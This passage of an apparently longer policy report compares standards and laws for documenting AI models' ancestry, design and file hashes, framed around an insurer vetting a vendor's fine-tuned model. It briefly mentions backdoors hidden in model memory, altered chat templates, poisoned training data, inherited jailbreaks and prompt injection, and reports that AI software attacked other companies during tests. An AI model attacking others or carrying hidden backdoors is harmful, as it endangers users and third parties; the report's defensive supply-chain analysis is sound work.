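| Hash value | A hash of the weights or other model files, or "unknown" | Code |
| Hash algorithm | The function that produced the hash | Standard name |
| Properties | Architecture, number of parameters and settings | Free text or several smaller fields |
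| Input-output properties | Types of data, context length and tokenizer | Free text or several smaller fields |
| Training properties | The methods used in pre-training and fine-tuning | Link, for example to a model card |
| Licence | The terms, and which parts of the model are open | Link |
| External references | Cards, papers and other documentation | Links |

The working group has no separate element for the base model. It puts ancestry under "model description", with capabilities, limitations and software dependencies. A consultancy that builds on a laboratory's model could fill in this element with "Sorts insurance letters by topic. May misread unusual abbreviations" and never mention the laboratory's model. A program that counts completed elements would count this one as complete. The laboratory might still appear under "model producer", but its name would not identify which model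 or release the consultancy started from.

Architecture falls under "model properties", which gives broad examples such as the type of network, the number of parameters, and popular designs like ResNet. Someone documenting Qwen3.8-Flash-Next could truthfully write "transformer, 176 billion parameters" and omit the separate memory that Fogel and colleagues used to hide a backdoor. The element allows a fuller answer, but the author has to know that the memory matters.

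The hash is much easier to check, but it has two weak points. First, an author without access to the file should enter "unknown". This is reasonable for a company that rents a closed model, but it would be a warning sign in the vendor's inventory, because the vendor runs the consultancy's model and should have the files. Second, the hash may cover the weights, the model file or "other model related artifacts". Many models come as several files, and the element has no place for the name of the file the author hashed. A careful author would hash a list of every file, as in the OpenSSF signing format.

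The security cluster covers known vulnerabilities under "vulnerability referencing". The working group wants this element to help users decide whether to deploy a model with a known risk, but accepts a static link to the provider's security page. The cluster also includes a link to the producer's security.txt file, a standard place for companies to post a contact for reporting flaws. It overlaps with the section Appel proposes for model cards, and its examples add defences against prompt injection.

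### How the list fits the general minimum elements

An AI product is also software, so the G7 elements supplement a general list for all software. The latest edition of that list, CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), was published on 29 July. It has 17 data fields and six practices, such as issuing a new inventory with every release. For AI, it mentions model cards and data cards as examples of other supply chain information that might be useful.

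Nine of the ten elements in the G7 metadata cluster appear in the July list under the same names. The tenth, on dependencies between components, changed in a way that matters for ancestry. In the G7 version, a dependency can be a component that the software includes or one from which it largely derives. CISA's July definition covers only a component that another one needs to operate.

The consultancy's model has its own full set of weights and runs without the laboratory's files, so its base model is a dependency under the G7 wording but not under CISA's. For an adapter, a small set of extra weights that works only on top of a base model, the base model would be a dependency under both. The G7 wording is the better choice for an author who wants to record a model's ancestry in machine-readable form.

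CISA also expects an inventory to be complete enough that a recipient can rule out a newly reported vulnerability if the affected component is not listed. Ruling out a vulnerability this way is sensible for a logging library but could be dangerous for a derived model, which may have inherited the flaw from an unlisted base model.

The two lists also differ on weights. CISA lets authors leave out files that are not code and defines its hash for "executable" components, so an author could follow the general list closely and never hash the weights. The G7 list uses the same definition but gives weights as an example.

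The July list handles missing information better. CISA tells authors to state whether they don't know a fact or are withholding it, and recipients may treat an inventory as incomplete if the author withholds essential data. Authors should also have a process for answering questions about security information they have removed. Knowing whether information is unknown or withheld helps the insurer decide whether to test the model or to ask the vendor or change the contract.

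### How CycloneDX and SPDX record the same facts

CISA describes CycloneDX and SPDX as the two widely used formats for software inventories. OWASP runs CycloneDX, which Ecma International has ratified as ECMA-424. CycloneDX has covered AI models since version 1.5. SPDX comes from the Linux Foundation, and version 3.0 extended it beyond software to AI models and datasets.

CycloneDX has an explicit place to record the base model. In the example in CycloneDX's *AI models and model cards*, the entry for an invented text-to-speech model lists its base under "ancestors", with a name, a version and links to the base model's own documents. The example gives no hash for the base, although the format allows one. Without a hash, a reader can see which release the developer claims to have used but can't confirm that a given file is that release.

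CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* recommends identifying the model itself with a package URL, which names the hosting site, publisher and model, followed by the hash of one exact version of the repository. The guide's example lists Alibaba Cloud as the manufacturer of a Qwen model and Hugging Face as the supplier, so a reader can tell who made the model and who delivered it. If a repository holds several compressed copies, each file can have its own entry. This suits GGUF, where the insurer's vendor would probably download one file out of many.

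The proposed standards partly cover design features. CycloneDX's *cdx:ai-ml Namespace Taxonomy* sets standard names for details such as the number of layers, the context length, the tokenizer and the fine-tuning method. A model's documentation can also include the full text of the chat template. An assessor could compare this text with the template in the downloaded file, which would expose the altered templates Pillar Security studied.

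The taxonomy has no standard name for a separate memory or for the way a mixture-of-experts model routes tokens. Its standard name for compression covers the number of bits but not whether the rounding scale depends on other customers' requests. These features need their own security tests. An author can add them in a slot for undefined settings, but chooses the name and meaning, so a scanner has no standard entry to look for.

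SPDX handles ancestry through relationship records, which can link any two items in an inventory. Hashes and package URLs work for models as they do for other software. The design fields are looser than in CycloneDX. According to nd-crane's *SPDX 3.0 AI Package*, the fields for model type, training and limitations are all optional and take plain text. SPDX's *hyperparameter* page describes how to record settings such as the number of layers as name-value pairs.

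The only rules specific to the SPDX AI profile, listed on SPDX's *AI* page, require exactly two licence records for each AI package: the licence its supplier declares and the one the inventory's author concludes is correct. A file can therefore conform to the profile without giving a base model, architecture or hash, so conformance provides much weaker assurance than the term suggests.

SPDX has some good features that the G7 list lacks. It has a field for autonomy and can include VEX statements about known vulnerabilities. It also has separate values for "none" and "no assertion", so a developer that trained a model from scratch could state that it has no base model.

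### ISO, ETSI and NIST

In 2026, SPDX 3.0 was at the Draft International Standard stage, when national standards bodies vote on a text (ISO, 2026). It would replace ISO/IEC 5962:2021, which covers SPDX 2.2.1 and has no fields for AI models or datasets. A contract that asks for an inventory "conforming to ISO/IEC 5962" should therefore specify the edition, or the vendor could comply using the 2021 one.

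ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 management standard for AI, also includes controls on documenting data resources and AI systems. Organisations decide what technical documentation each audience needs, so the insurer could not tell from a certificate whether the base model is documented.

The European standards body ETSI published baseline security requirements for AI models and systems in 2025. Developers who follow them must document the system's design and publish hashes for the model components they share. The requirements also mention training data sources, limitations and likely failures as things to document. They are firmer about hashes than the G7 list is, but they don't prescribe a field for the base model or for particular design features.

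NIST's work is at an earlier stage. Its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, stresses keeping information about data, system design, model development and outputs, but does not list specific fields. In 2025 NIST began drafting a standard for documenting models and datasets, which it planned to pass to a standards organisation to finish. It circulated an outline that does not yet specify what developers should document.

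### What each standard would tell the insurer

Friedman and Leiserson (2026) propose a smaller core list in *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo for the US think tank Institute for Security and Technology. The list has nine facts about each model and nine about each dataset, to combine with an ordinary software inventory. They chose facts that suppliers could provide consistently today. The table compares this list with the other standards on the same questions.

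| Standard | Which base model? | Which design features? | Which exact file? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's general list | Only if the model needs its base to run | No | Yes for executable components, unless the hash is unknown or withheld |
| G7 list | If the author includes it in the description or records it as a dependency | Basic type and size; unusual features only if the author volunteers them | Usually, but the hash may be "unknown" and has no file name |
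| CycloneDX | Yes, if the author fills in "ancestors" | Common settings have standard names; memory and expert routing do not | Yes, if the author gives the package URL with its version hash or a file hash |
| SPDX 3.0 | Yes, if the author adds a relationship record | Model type in free text; settings as name-value pairs | Yes, if the author adds a hash |
| Friedman and Leiserson's core | Yes, in a "lineage" field | No | Yes, in an "integrity reference" field |
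| ETSI requirements | No specific field | Design records, with no specified features | Yes, for components the developer shares |

None of the proposed standards reliably documents a model's design. The two formats do best on the base model and the file, but only when authors fill in optional fields, and the measurements by Erfan and colleagues suggest that many will leave them blank. A good contract for the insurer would combine a CycloneDX file, in which "ancestors" and the file hashes are compulsory, with a short list of the design features that the team wants to test.

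Friedman and Leiserson understandably omitted architecture, because they wanted a list that everyone could complete. An assessor who has downloaded a model can get most of its design from the configuration file. An insurer that never sees the files needs that design information far more, but their core list would give it only a link to the model card.

### What free text and bare links cost

The G7 list leaves much of the useful information in fields that take prose or a link. Ancestry, limitations and unusual design features will usually be prose, while training methods, licences, the security policy and known vulnerabilities can be links. This hardly matters to a person reading one inventory, but companies build inventories so that programs can search hundreds at once.

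Suppose a warning comes out about release 1.3 of Heron-8B-Chat, the base of the invented Larkfield model. A large company holds inventories for 300 products, and 40 of those products contain models made from that release. Of the 40 inventories, 25 list the base with a standard identifier, nine mention "Heron 8B" or "the Heron chat model" in a description, and six only link to a model card.

A search for the identifier finds 25 of the 40 products. If the company follows CISA's expectation that a component missing from the inventory is missing from the product, it will wrongly clear the other 15. A looser search for "Heron" finds nine more, but it also returns every product whose description merely compares its model with Heron, and it doesn't distinguish release 1.3 from 1.2. For the last six, somebody has to open the links and read the model cards. These cards are the prose documents that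 the inventory was supposed to improve on, and CycloneDX's own guide describes the linked Hugging Face card as "mostly unstructured information".

When an inventory links to a page, the author's signature on the inventory protects the page's address but not its contents. The developer can later rewrite or delete the page, and the signature remains valid. Including the page's hash in the inventory would at least reveal the change.

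Structured fields can also fail, since even a small, easily fixed naming error can hide correctly recorded information from a scanner. The CycloneDX taxonomy defines a property called "tune_method" for how a developer fine-tuned a model, but its own example spells it "tuning_method". A program looking for the first spelling would miss the property in inventories that copied the example.

### Practitioners' criticisms

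Friedman and Leiserson support bills of materials for AI, and partly for that reason they criticize the G7 list. They doubt that a list can set a minimum when its authors call it "not mandatory". This seems the weaker part of their case, because CISA's general list creates no new requirements either, and Friedman and Leiserson themselves say that the 2021 US list it replaced helped shape tools, standards and regulations around the world.

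Friedman and Leiserson are more convincing about elements that are too open-ended to compare. Under "security controls", the G7 examples range from encryption and physical controls to training a model against hostile inputs. One vendor could write "encrypted storage" and another "prompt-injection filter", and both would have completed the element. Friedman and Leiserson would postpone such elements until people agree on a vocabulary. They count 48 elements in the G7 list, but its clusters add up to 50.

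They also object that the G7 list, unlike the 2021 software list, did not grow out of broad community participation. The working group calls its list a first step and says it is open to refinement. CISA asked for public comments on a draft before it published the July list, so doing the same for the AI elements would be an obvious next step.

Secrecy is a harder problem for any list. Friedman and Leiserson acknowledge that the facts will often be missing for the most widely used models, because many of the largest commercial developers treat training data and ancestry as trade secrets. They would still keep the fields and have suppliers mark what is missing, partly because they hope visible gaps will change what customers expect. This is probably the right approach, since the insurer can more easily negotiate over information marked as missing than over information nobody thought to request.

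Another complaint is that inventories go out of date. A model behind an online service can change several times a month, and an AI agent may call tools and fetch documents that its inventory doesn't list. CISA proposes a new inventory for every version and, for online services, a programming interface that returns a snapshot of the current components. It admits that frequent updates could overwhelm the provider and the customer. Snapshots would help the insurer notice that the vendor had replaced model B with a compressed copy, but they would not show which model answered a particular letter. Friedman and Leiserson accept that a bill of materials can't capture how a system behaves at a given moment.

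The tools are also weak. Friedman and Leiserson describe the practical use of inventories for AI as still in its infancy, although several companies now sell inventories of AI components. CISA is more optimistic about software inventories, writing that recipients can now expect the data to be accurate. That is premature for models, since OWASP's generator seems to miss much of what developers write in their model cards. CISA's list also doesn't cover confirming that the data is accurate and complete. CISA suggests analysing the finished program to find components that the inventory omits, which works for software libraries but won't reveal a model's ancestry.

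Even a complete inventory has to be checked against records of known vulnerabilities. For ordinary software, a program can compare the inventory with suppliers' VEX statements and other advisories. CISA expects this to save a good deal of time, and the G7 working group also relies on it. The comparison should work for the libraries in the insurer's product but will rarely work for weaknesses in the weights, because neither the CVE list nor the AI Vulnerability Database covers many of them.

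The G7's link to known vulnerabilities doesn't fill this gap, because somebody still has to write the vulnerability entries it points to. Until then, the main benefit is that a company that reads about a flaw in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next can search its own records for products that contain the model or one derived from it, provided that its suppliers recorded the model's ancestry where a program can find it.

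## Laws and purchasing rules that require model documentation

Suppliers are more likely to record a model's ancestry if a law or a large customer requires it. By December 2026, the European Union, California and the US government all had rules that call for some documentation of AI models. These rules are mainly meant to address copyright, catastrophic harm and political bias, so any help they give security assessors is largely incidental.

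### The EU's duties for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates models separately from the products that contain them. It calls a model general-purpose if it can do a wide range of tasks and companies can build it into many kinds of product. Most large language models qualify. Since 2 August 2025, a company that puts such a model on the EU market has had four duties under Article 53:

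1. Keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and for national authorities.
2. Give companies that build products on the model enough documentation to understand what it can and can't do.
3. Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
4. Publish a summary of the content that went into training.

Developers of general-purpose AI models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the EU AI Act. If the Act classes a model as a systemic risk, its developer must also test it against attacks, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from intruders.

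The EU AI Act only outlines the documentation, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can choose to sign, gives the details. Signing is not conclusive evidence that a developer complies with the Act, and developers that don't sign have the same legal duties. Signatories agree to update their documentation when the model changes and to keep old versions for 10 years.

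### The Model Documentation Form

The Code includes a form for all this, the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which marks who should receive each answer. Developers should give companies building on the model their share without waiting for a request. The authorities have to ask, through the AI Office, and may ask only for what they strictly need. These are the items that matter most to a security assessor:

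| Item | What the developer writes | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | The name, and the version where there are several, of any general-purpose model it modified or fine-tuned | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Architecture | A general description, in about 20 words | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Design specifications | The key design choices and the reasons for them, in about 100 words | Yes | Yes | No |
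| Size | The number of parameters | To two significant figures | A range | A range |
| Authenticity | A hash of the files or the address of the service, where available | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training process | The main stages and techniques, in about 400 words | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kinds of data source | Ticked boxes, such as web crawling, user data or synthetic data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How it obtained the data | About 300 words, including any models that generated synthetic data | Yes | Yes | No |
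| Data processing | How it cleaned and prepared the data, in about 300 words | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Required software | Programs and versions needed to run the model | No | No | Yes |

The base model entry is the best part of the form. All three groups receive it, and the G7's list of elements has no separate item for it. But it applies only when the developer modified or fine-tuned an existing model. If the developer trained a new model on text that another model generated, the other model's name belongs under the data item. Companies building on the new model don't receive that item, though the subliminal learning experiments suggest they might want the name.

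The rule for hashes seems backwards because the AI Office gets the hash but the company that will load the files, which has much more use for it, doesn't. Many developers publish hashes anyway, and a company can request more information than the form gives it. Signatories should normally answer within 14 days, but they have to answer only if the company needs the information to understand the model's capabilities and limits or to comply with the Act. They can still protect trade secrets.

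Twenty words are enough to describe an architecture usefully if the author knows which details matter. For Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, Alibaba could write "48 layers, 36 of which compress earlier text into a fixed-size state, plus a 51-billion-parameter lookup memory". An assessor who read that would know to check the memory for tampering, but would not learn this from the form's own example, "a transformer architecture".

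The form has no item for security tests, known flaws or where to report them. One item covers measures to detect unsuitable data, but its examples are illegal content, sexual images and personal data, not poisoned documents. Only the authorities receive the answer to that item.

### How the insurer's product escapes

Consider the insurer's product, where a laboratory's open-weight model passed through a consultancy and a vendor. Each step weakens the duty to document.

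The laboratory is probably exempt from the first two duties. Article 53 lifts them for models under a free and open-source licence if the developer publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, unless the model poses systemic risk. A developer can therefore qualify without disclosing which earlier models its own was built from. It must still have a copyright policy and publish the training summary.

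The consultancy probably has no duties. Under guidelines the Commission published in 2025, a company that modifies a model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the consultancy made three training passes over 3,000 letters of 500 tokens each, it would have processed 4.5 million tokens. If the laboratory had trained on 36 trillion tokens, as Alibaba did for Qwen 3, the consultancy would have used about one eight-millionth as many. Even a company over the threshold would have to document only its own changes.

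The vendor is a downstream provider under the Code, so it can receive whatever documentation exists, but it must respect its confidentiality. The insurer only uses the product, and the form has no column for such users. Article 53 therefore doesn't require anyone in the chain to tell the insurer which base model it is running.

The public summary of training content comes closest to filling this gap, although copyright was the main reason for it. The Commission's template includes the name of any general-purpose model that the developer modified or that generated its synthetic data. Open models aren't exempt. But the consultancy has no duties, so it doesn't have to write a summary, and the insurer can look up the laboratory's only if it already knows about the laboratory's model.

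Stricter rules would apply if the vendor's software helped set prices for life or health insurance, because the Act would class it as high-risk. Friedman and Leiserson note that the Act then requires documentation of the system's architecture, software components, training methods, datasets, data provenance and tests. This is much closer to what an assessor needs, but it is meant for authorities and certifying bodies to judge whether the product complies. The insurer would get instructions for use rather than the full documentation.

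### New dates and first enforcement

In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as pricing life insurance, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The original date for the first group was 2 August 2026. Systems on sale before the new dates are exempt unless their makers change them significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

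The European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), did not change the dates for general-purpose models, but it should help with provenance once the high-risk rules apply. The rules already required makers of high-risk products to have a written agreement with their suppliers about the information and technical access they need. The new text names AI models among the things supplied and allows fines for breaking the rule. Open-source general-purpose models are not exempt. The law doesn't list what the agreement must contain, so the maker still has to know to ask for the base model and the hashes.

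On 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself, require developers to reduce risks, fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, or have models withdrawn. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* (2026) describes informal talks with developers as the "first tool of choice", with these powers in reserve.

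The EU AI Office sent its first formal requests for information under the AI Act in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to the 24th, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to the 29th. According to Mondaq, one set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published a detailed training summary and hadn't taken part in informal talks. A year after the duty to publish that summary began, those companies' customers therefore still lacked the one public document that should name a base model.

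The security questions mostly concern what models might do to other people. *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, on the Swiss site cash.ch, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic admitted their software attacked other companies during tests, and that the AI Office is checking whether developers control large models well enough to prevent this. An insurer worries more about attacks on the model, though some of the same remedies apply.

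The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announces a dedicated channel through which companies that build on a model can report its developer for breaking the rules. The vendor could use it if a closed-model developer refused to hand over its part of the form.

### California's two laws

California has one law on the risks of the largest models and another on training data. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a level that only the largest projects reach. When these developers release a new or substantially changed model, they must publish a report giving the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and restrictions on use, and a way to contact the developer.

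Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must add a summary of how they assessed catastrophic risks, what they found and how much outsiders took part. The law defines these as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm from a model that obeys instructions hidden in insurance letters would normally be far below that threshold.

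A model card or system card that contains these facts satisfies the law. It does not have to describe the architecture, the base model, the files or ordinary attack tests. Developers can also remove details to protect trade secrets or cybersecurity, but they must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as their reasons for removing it allow. This requirement separates "unknown" from "withheld" information, as CISA wants software inventories to do, and is one of the more useful parts of the law for an assessor.

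The other law, AB 2013, also covers much smaller companies. It applies to anyone who makes a generative AI system available to the public in California, or who substantially modifies one, which can include fine-tuning. They must post a summary of the training data on their website, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the kinds and rough number of examples, the collection dates, any cleaning, and whether the data includes copyrighted works, personal information or synthetic text.

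The sources and dates could help a security team trace a poisoned dataset, but the law requires only a high-level summary, so a developer could describe its sources as "publicly available web pages". The developer must disclose whether it used synthetic data, but not which model generated it. The required disclosures also don't include the base model.

### What federal agencies ask vendors for

The US government's purchasing memorandum M-26-04 mentions model cards by name. It implements President Trump's July 2025 order that agencies buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The Office of Management and Budget, which sets government purchasing policy, issued the memorandum that December and gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures.

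For each language model, an agency should obtain at least four things: the vendor's acceptable-use policy, a model, system or data card, guidance for users, and a way for users to report bad outputs. An agency that wants to know more can ask about training, bias testing, the controls the agency can set, and changes made by anyone other than the original developer.

The question about later changes is the closest the memorandum comes to covering provenance, and it is optional. The basic requirement doesn't specify what a model card must contain, so Larkfield's vague card, with its "leading open-source language model" and "rigorous security testing", would count. The president's order also told agencies to avoid demanding weights or other sensitive technical data where practicable, so an agency that wants hashes or design details should expect some resistance. It can still require them in a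 contract under its ordinary security requirements.

### The order to remove DeepSeek

To comply with a US government order against DeepSeek, federal civilian agencies have to know their suppliers' base models. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reports that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin signed the order on 24 July 2026 under a 2018 law on supply chain security. It took effect that month, but the department made it public only on 19 October. Agencies must remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them. The order also covers other companies' offerings "built using DeepSeek implementations".

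The department gave several reasons. DeepSeek collects and stores users' data in China and sends their prompts and the model's answers to servers there. Forensic analyses had found security and privacy vulnerabilities. The models could also produce inaccurate, biased or harmful content.

The first reason strongly supports banning DeepSeek's own app, but it doesn't apply to a copy of the weights on an American server that can't send data to China. An order aimed only at data leaving the country could have permitted such copies. The case for covering them rests on the other reasons and on the research showing that fine-tuned models inherit weaknesses from their base. That research isn't specific to DeepSeek, so an agency that replaced a DeepSeek derivative with a derivative of another open-weight model would still face inherited jailbreaks.

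It is also hard to tell how far "built using" extends. Suppose an agency asks its vendors to confirm that they comply:

| What the vendor sells | Does the phrase cover it? | What documentation would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's model, fine-tuned and renamed | Almost certainly | The base model's name |
| A service that sends some requests to a DeepSeek model | Almost certainly | A list of every model that may answer |
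| A new model with DeepSeek's architecture and its own weights | Unclear | The configuration file or a design description, plus a statement that there is no base model |
| Another company's model, trained partly on text that DeepSeek's models wrote | Unclear | The names of the models that generated the training data |

The last row has a real example. NVIDIA's card for Nemotron 3 Super lists versions of DeepSeek among the models that wrote parts of its training data. A strict reading of the order would therefore catch an American company that documented its model carefully, and miss a competitor that used the same kind of data but didn't disclose it. My main worry about the order is that a ban that depends on disclosure, without a duty to disclose, gives vendors a reason to document less.

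The department advised agencies to watch network traffic, log more activity and use tools that prevent data loss while they remove the products. Those measures could catch a program that sends data to DeepSeek, but not a renamed copy of a DeepSeek model running on the vendor's own machines. Only the vendor can report such a copy, and it may not know about it. The agency would then have to find out by luck, which is how people learned the base of Composer 2 and began to question Rakuten AI 3.0.

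The order does not cover the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies or national security systems. Congress separately prohibited intelligence agencies from using DeepSeek, in a provision that AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*. A vendor that sells both to intelligence agencies and to agencies covered by the order may therefore have to answer the same question about a model's ancestry under two sets of rules.

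### How much of this is security information

Together, the rules produce a fair amount of information about training data and catastrophic risk, but very little about whether a particular product is easy to attack.

| Rule | Main concern | Base model named? | Results of attack tests? | Who sees the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU documentation form | Supervision, and helping companies build on models | Yes | No | Authorities and companies building on the model |
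| EU training summary | Copyright | Yes | No | Anyone |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic harm | No | Only for catastrophic risks, from the largest developers | Anyone |
| California's AB 2013 | Training data | No | No | Anyone |
| Federal memorandum M-26-04 | Accuracy and political neutrality | Only if the card includes it | Only if the card includes them | The agency buying the model |
| DeepSeek order | National security | Agencies need it, but the order sets no format for it | No | No set recipient |

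The copyright rules can still help security assessors, because a publisher checking whether a developer copied its books and an assessor checking whether a developer used a poisoned dataset need much the same list of training data sources. The lists are less useful when developers describe their sources in broad categories, since a warning about poisoned data usually concerns one named dataset.

The safety rules are less useful to an assessor. Evidence that a model won't help someone build a weapon has little bearing on whether a customer's letter can make the model leak another customer's address. The EU requires attack tests for models with systemic risk, but the results go to the AI Office. None of these rules requires that buyers be told the success rate of prompt injection against the version they are buying, which was the most useful line on the detailed Larkfield card.

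### Getting suppliers to write inventories and buyers to ask for them

In their June 2026 memo, Friedman and Leiserson argue that bills of materials for AI remain rare, even though the file formats already exist, because customers and suppliers are each waiting for the other to act. Customers can't ask for anything precise because there is no agreed minimum, and suppliers won't spend money on a document that few customers request.

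Either experts or the government could move first, but relying on one alone could carry significant risks. If experts wrote a standard with no customers waiting for it, the work could drag on as an "academic exercise". If the government demanded inventories by a certain date, vendors might each invent their own version, customers would struggle to compare them, and industry would be more likely to fight the rule.

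The memo proposes starting with a smaller requirement that does not depend on a standard. A government contract would require the vendor to know what is in its product and to answer questions about it. The payment card industry already has a similar rule, which requires an inventory of the software in systems that handle card data but does not prescribe its format. The memo's sample clause extends the inventory to models, datasets, document stores, tools and services, and requires it to be good enough for the vendor to quickly assess the effect of a newly reported flaw.

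With the inventory, customers could then pass on a warning and ask whether it affects them, or ask whether the product contains a particular component. For the second use, Friedman and Leiserson point to a law that makes federal contractors certify that they don't use chips from three Chinese companies. The DeepSeek order, which became public four months after their memo, calls for the same kind of answer about models.

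Their sample clause might not produce it, though. It covers components "incorporated into or configured as part of" the system, and that wording, like CISA's definition of a dependency, may leave out the base of a fine-tuned model. A vendor could honestly list the consultancy's model and omit DeepSeek. The memo's list of data fields does include "model lineage", so copying that phrase into the contract clause would fix this.

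The memo also acknowledges that if the vendor keeps the inventory to itself, the customer has only the vendor's word that it exists. Friedman and Leiserson suggest relying on contract law, laws against false claims to the government, and outside certifiers. The memo recommends letting vendors mark a model's history as unknown. This would give an honest vendor a safe answer to the DeepSeek question, which it lacks if the only choices are "yes" and "no". An agency could still refuse to buy the product because the model's history is unknown.

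The full inventory would come later. Sample legislation in the memo gives officials 540 days to work out the inventory's minimum contents with a group from industry, universities and civil society, and another 180 days to make inventories a condition of new contracts. If Congress passed the legislation on 1 January 2027, agencies could start requiring inventories around the end of 2028. Friedman and Leiserson want a neutral non-profit to convene the group, and their own institute could presumably fill that role.

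I think the two-step plan is right, mainly because the first step requires few resources and the DeepSeek order has already created a need for it. There is some sign that demand works even before it becomes law. Friedman and Leiserson know of more than one major contractor that claims to keep internal AI inventories, possibly because it expects the government to ask for them. A private company such as the insurer can put the clause, including the words about lineage, into its next contract with the vendor without waiting for Congress.
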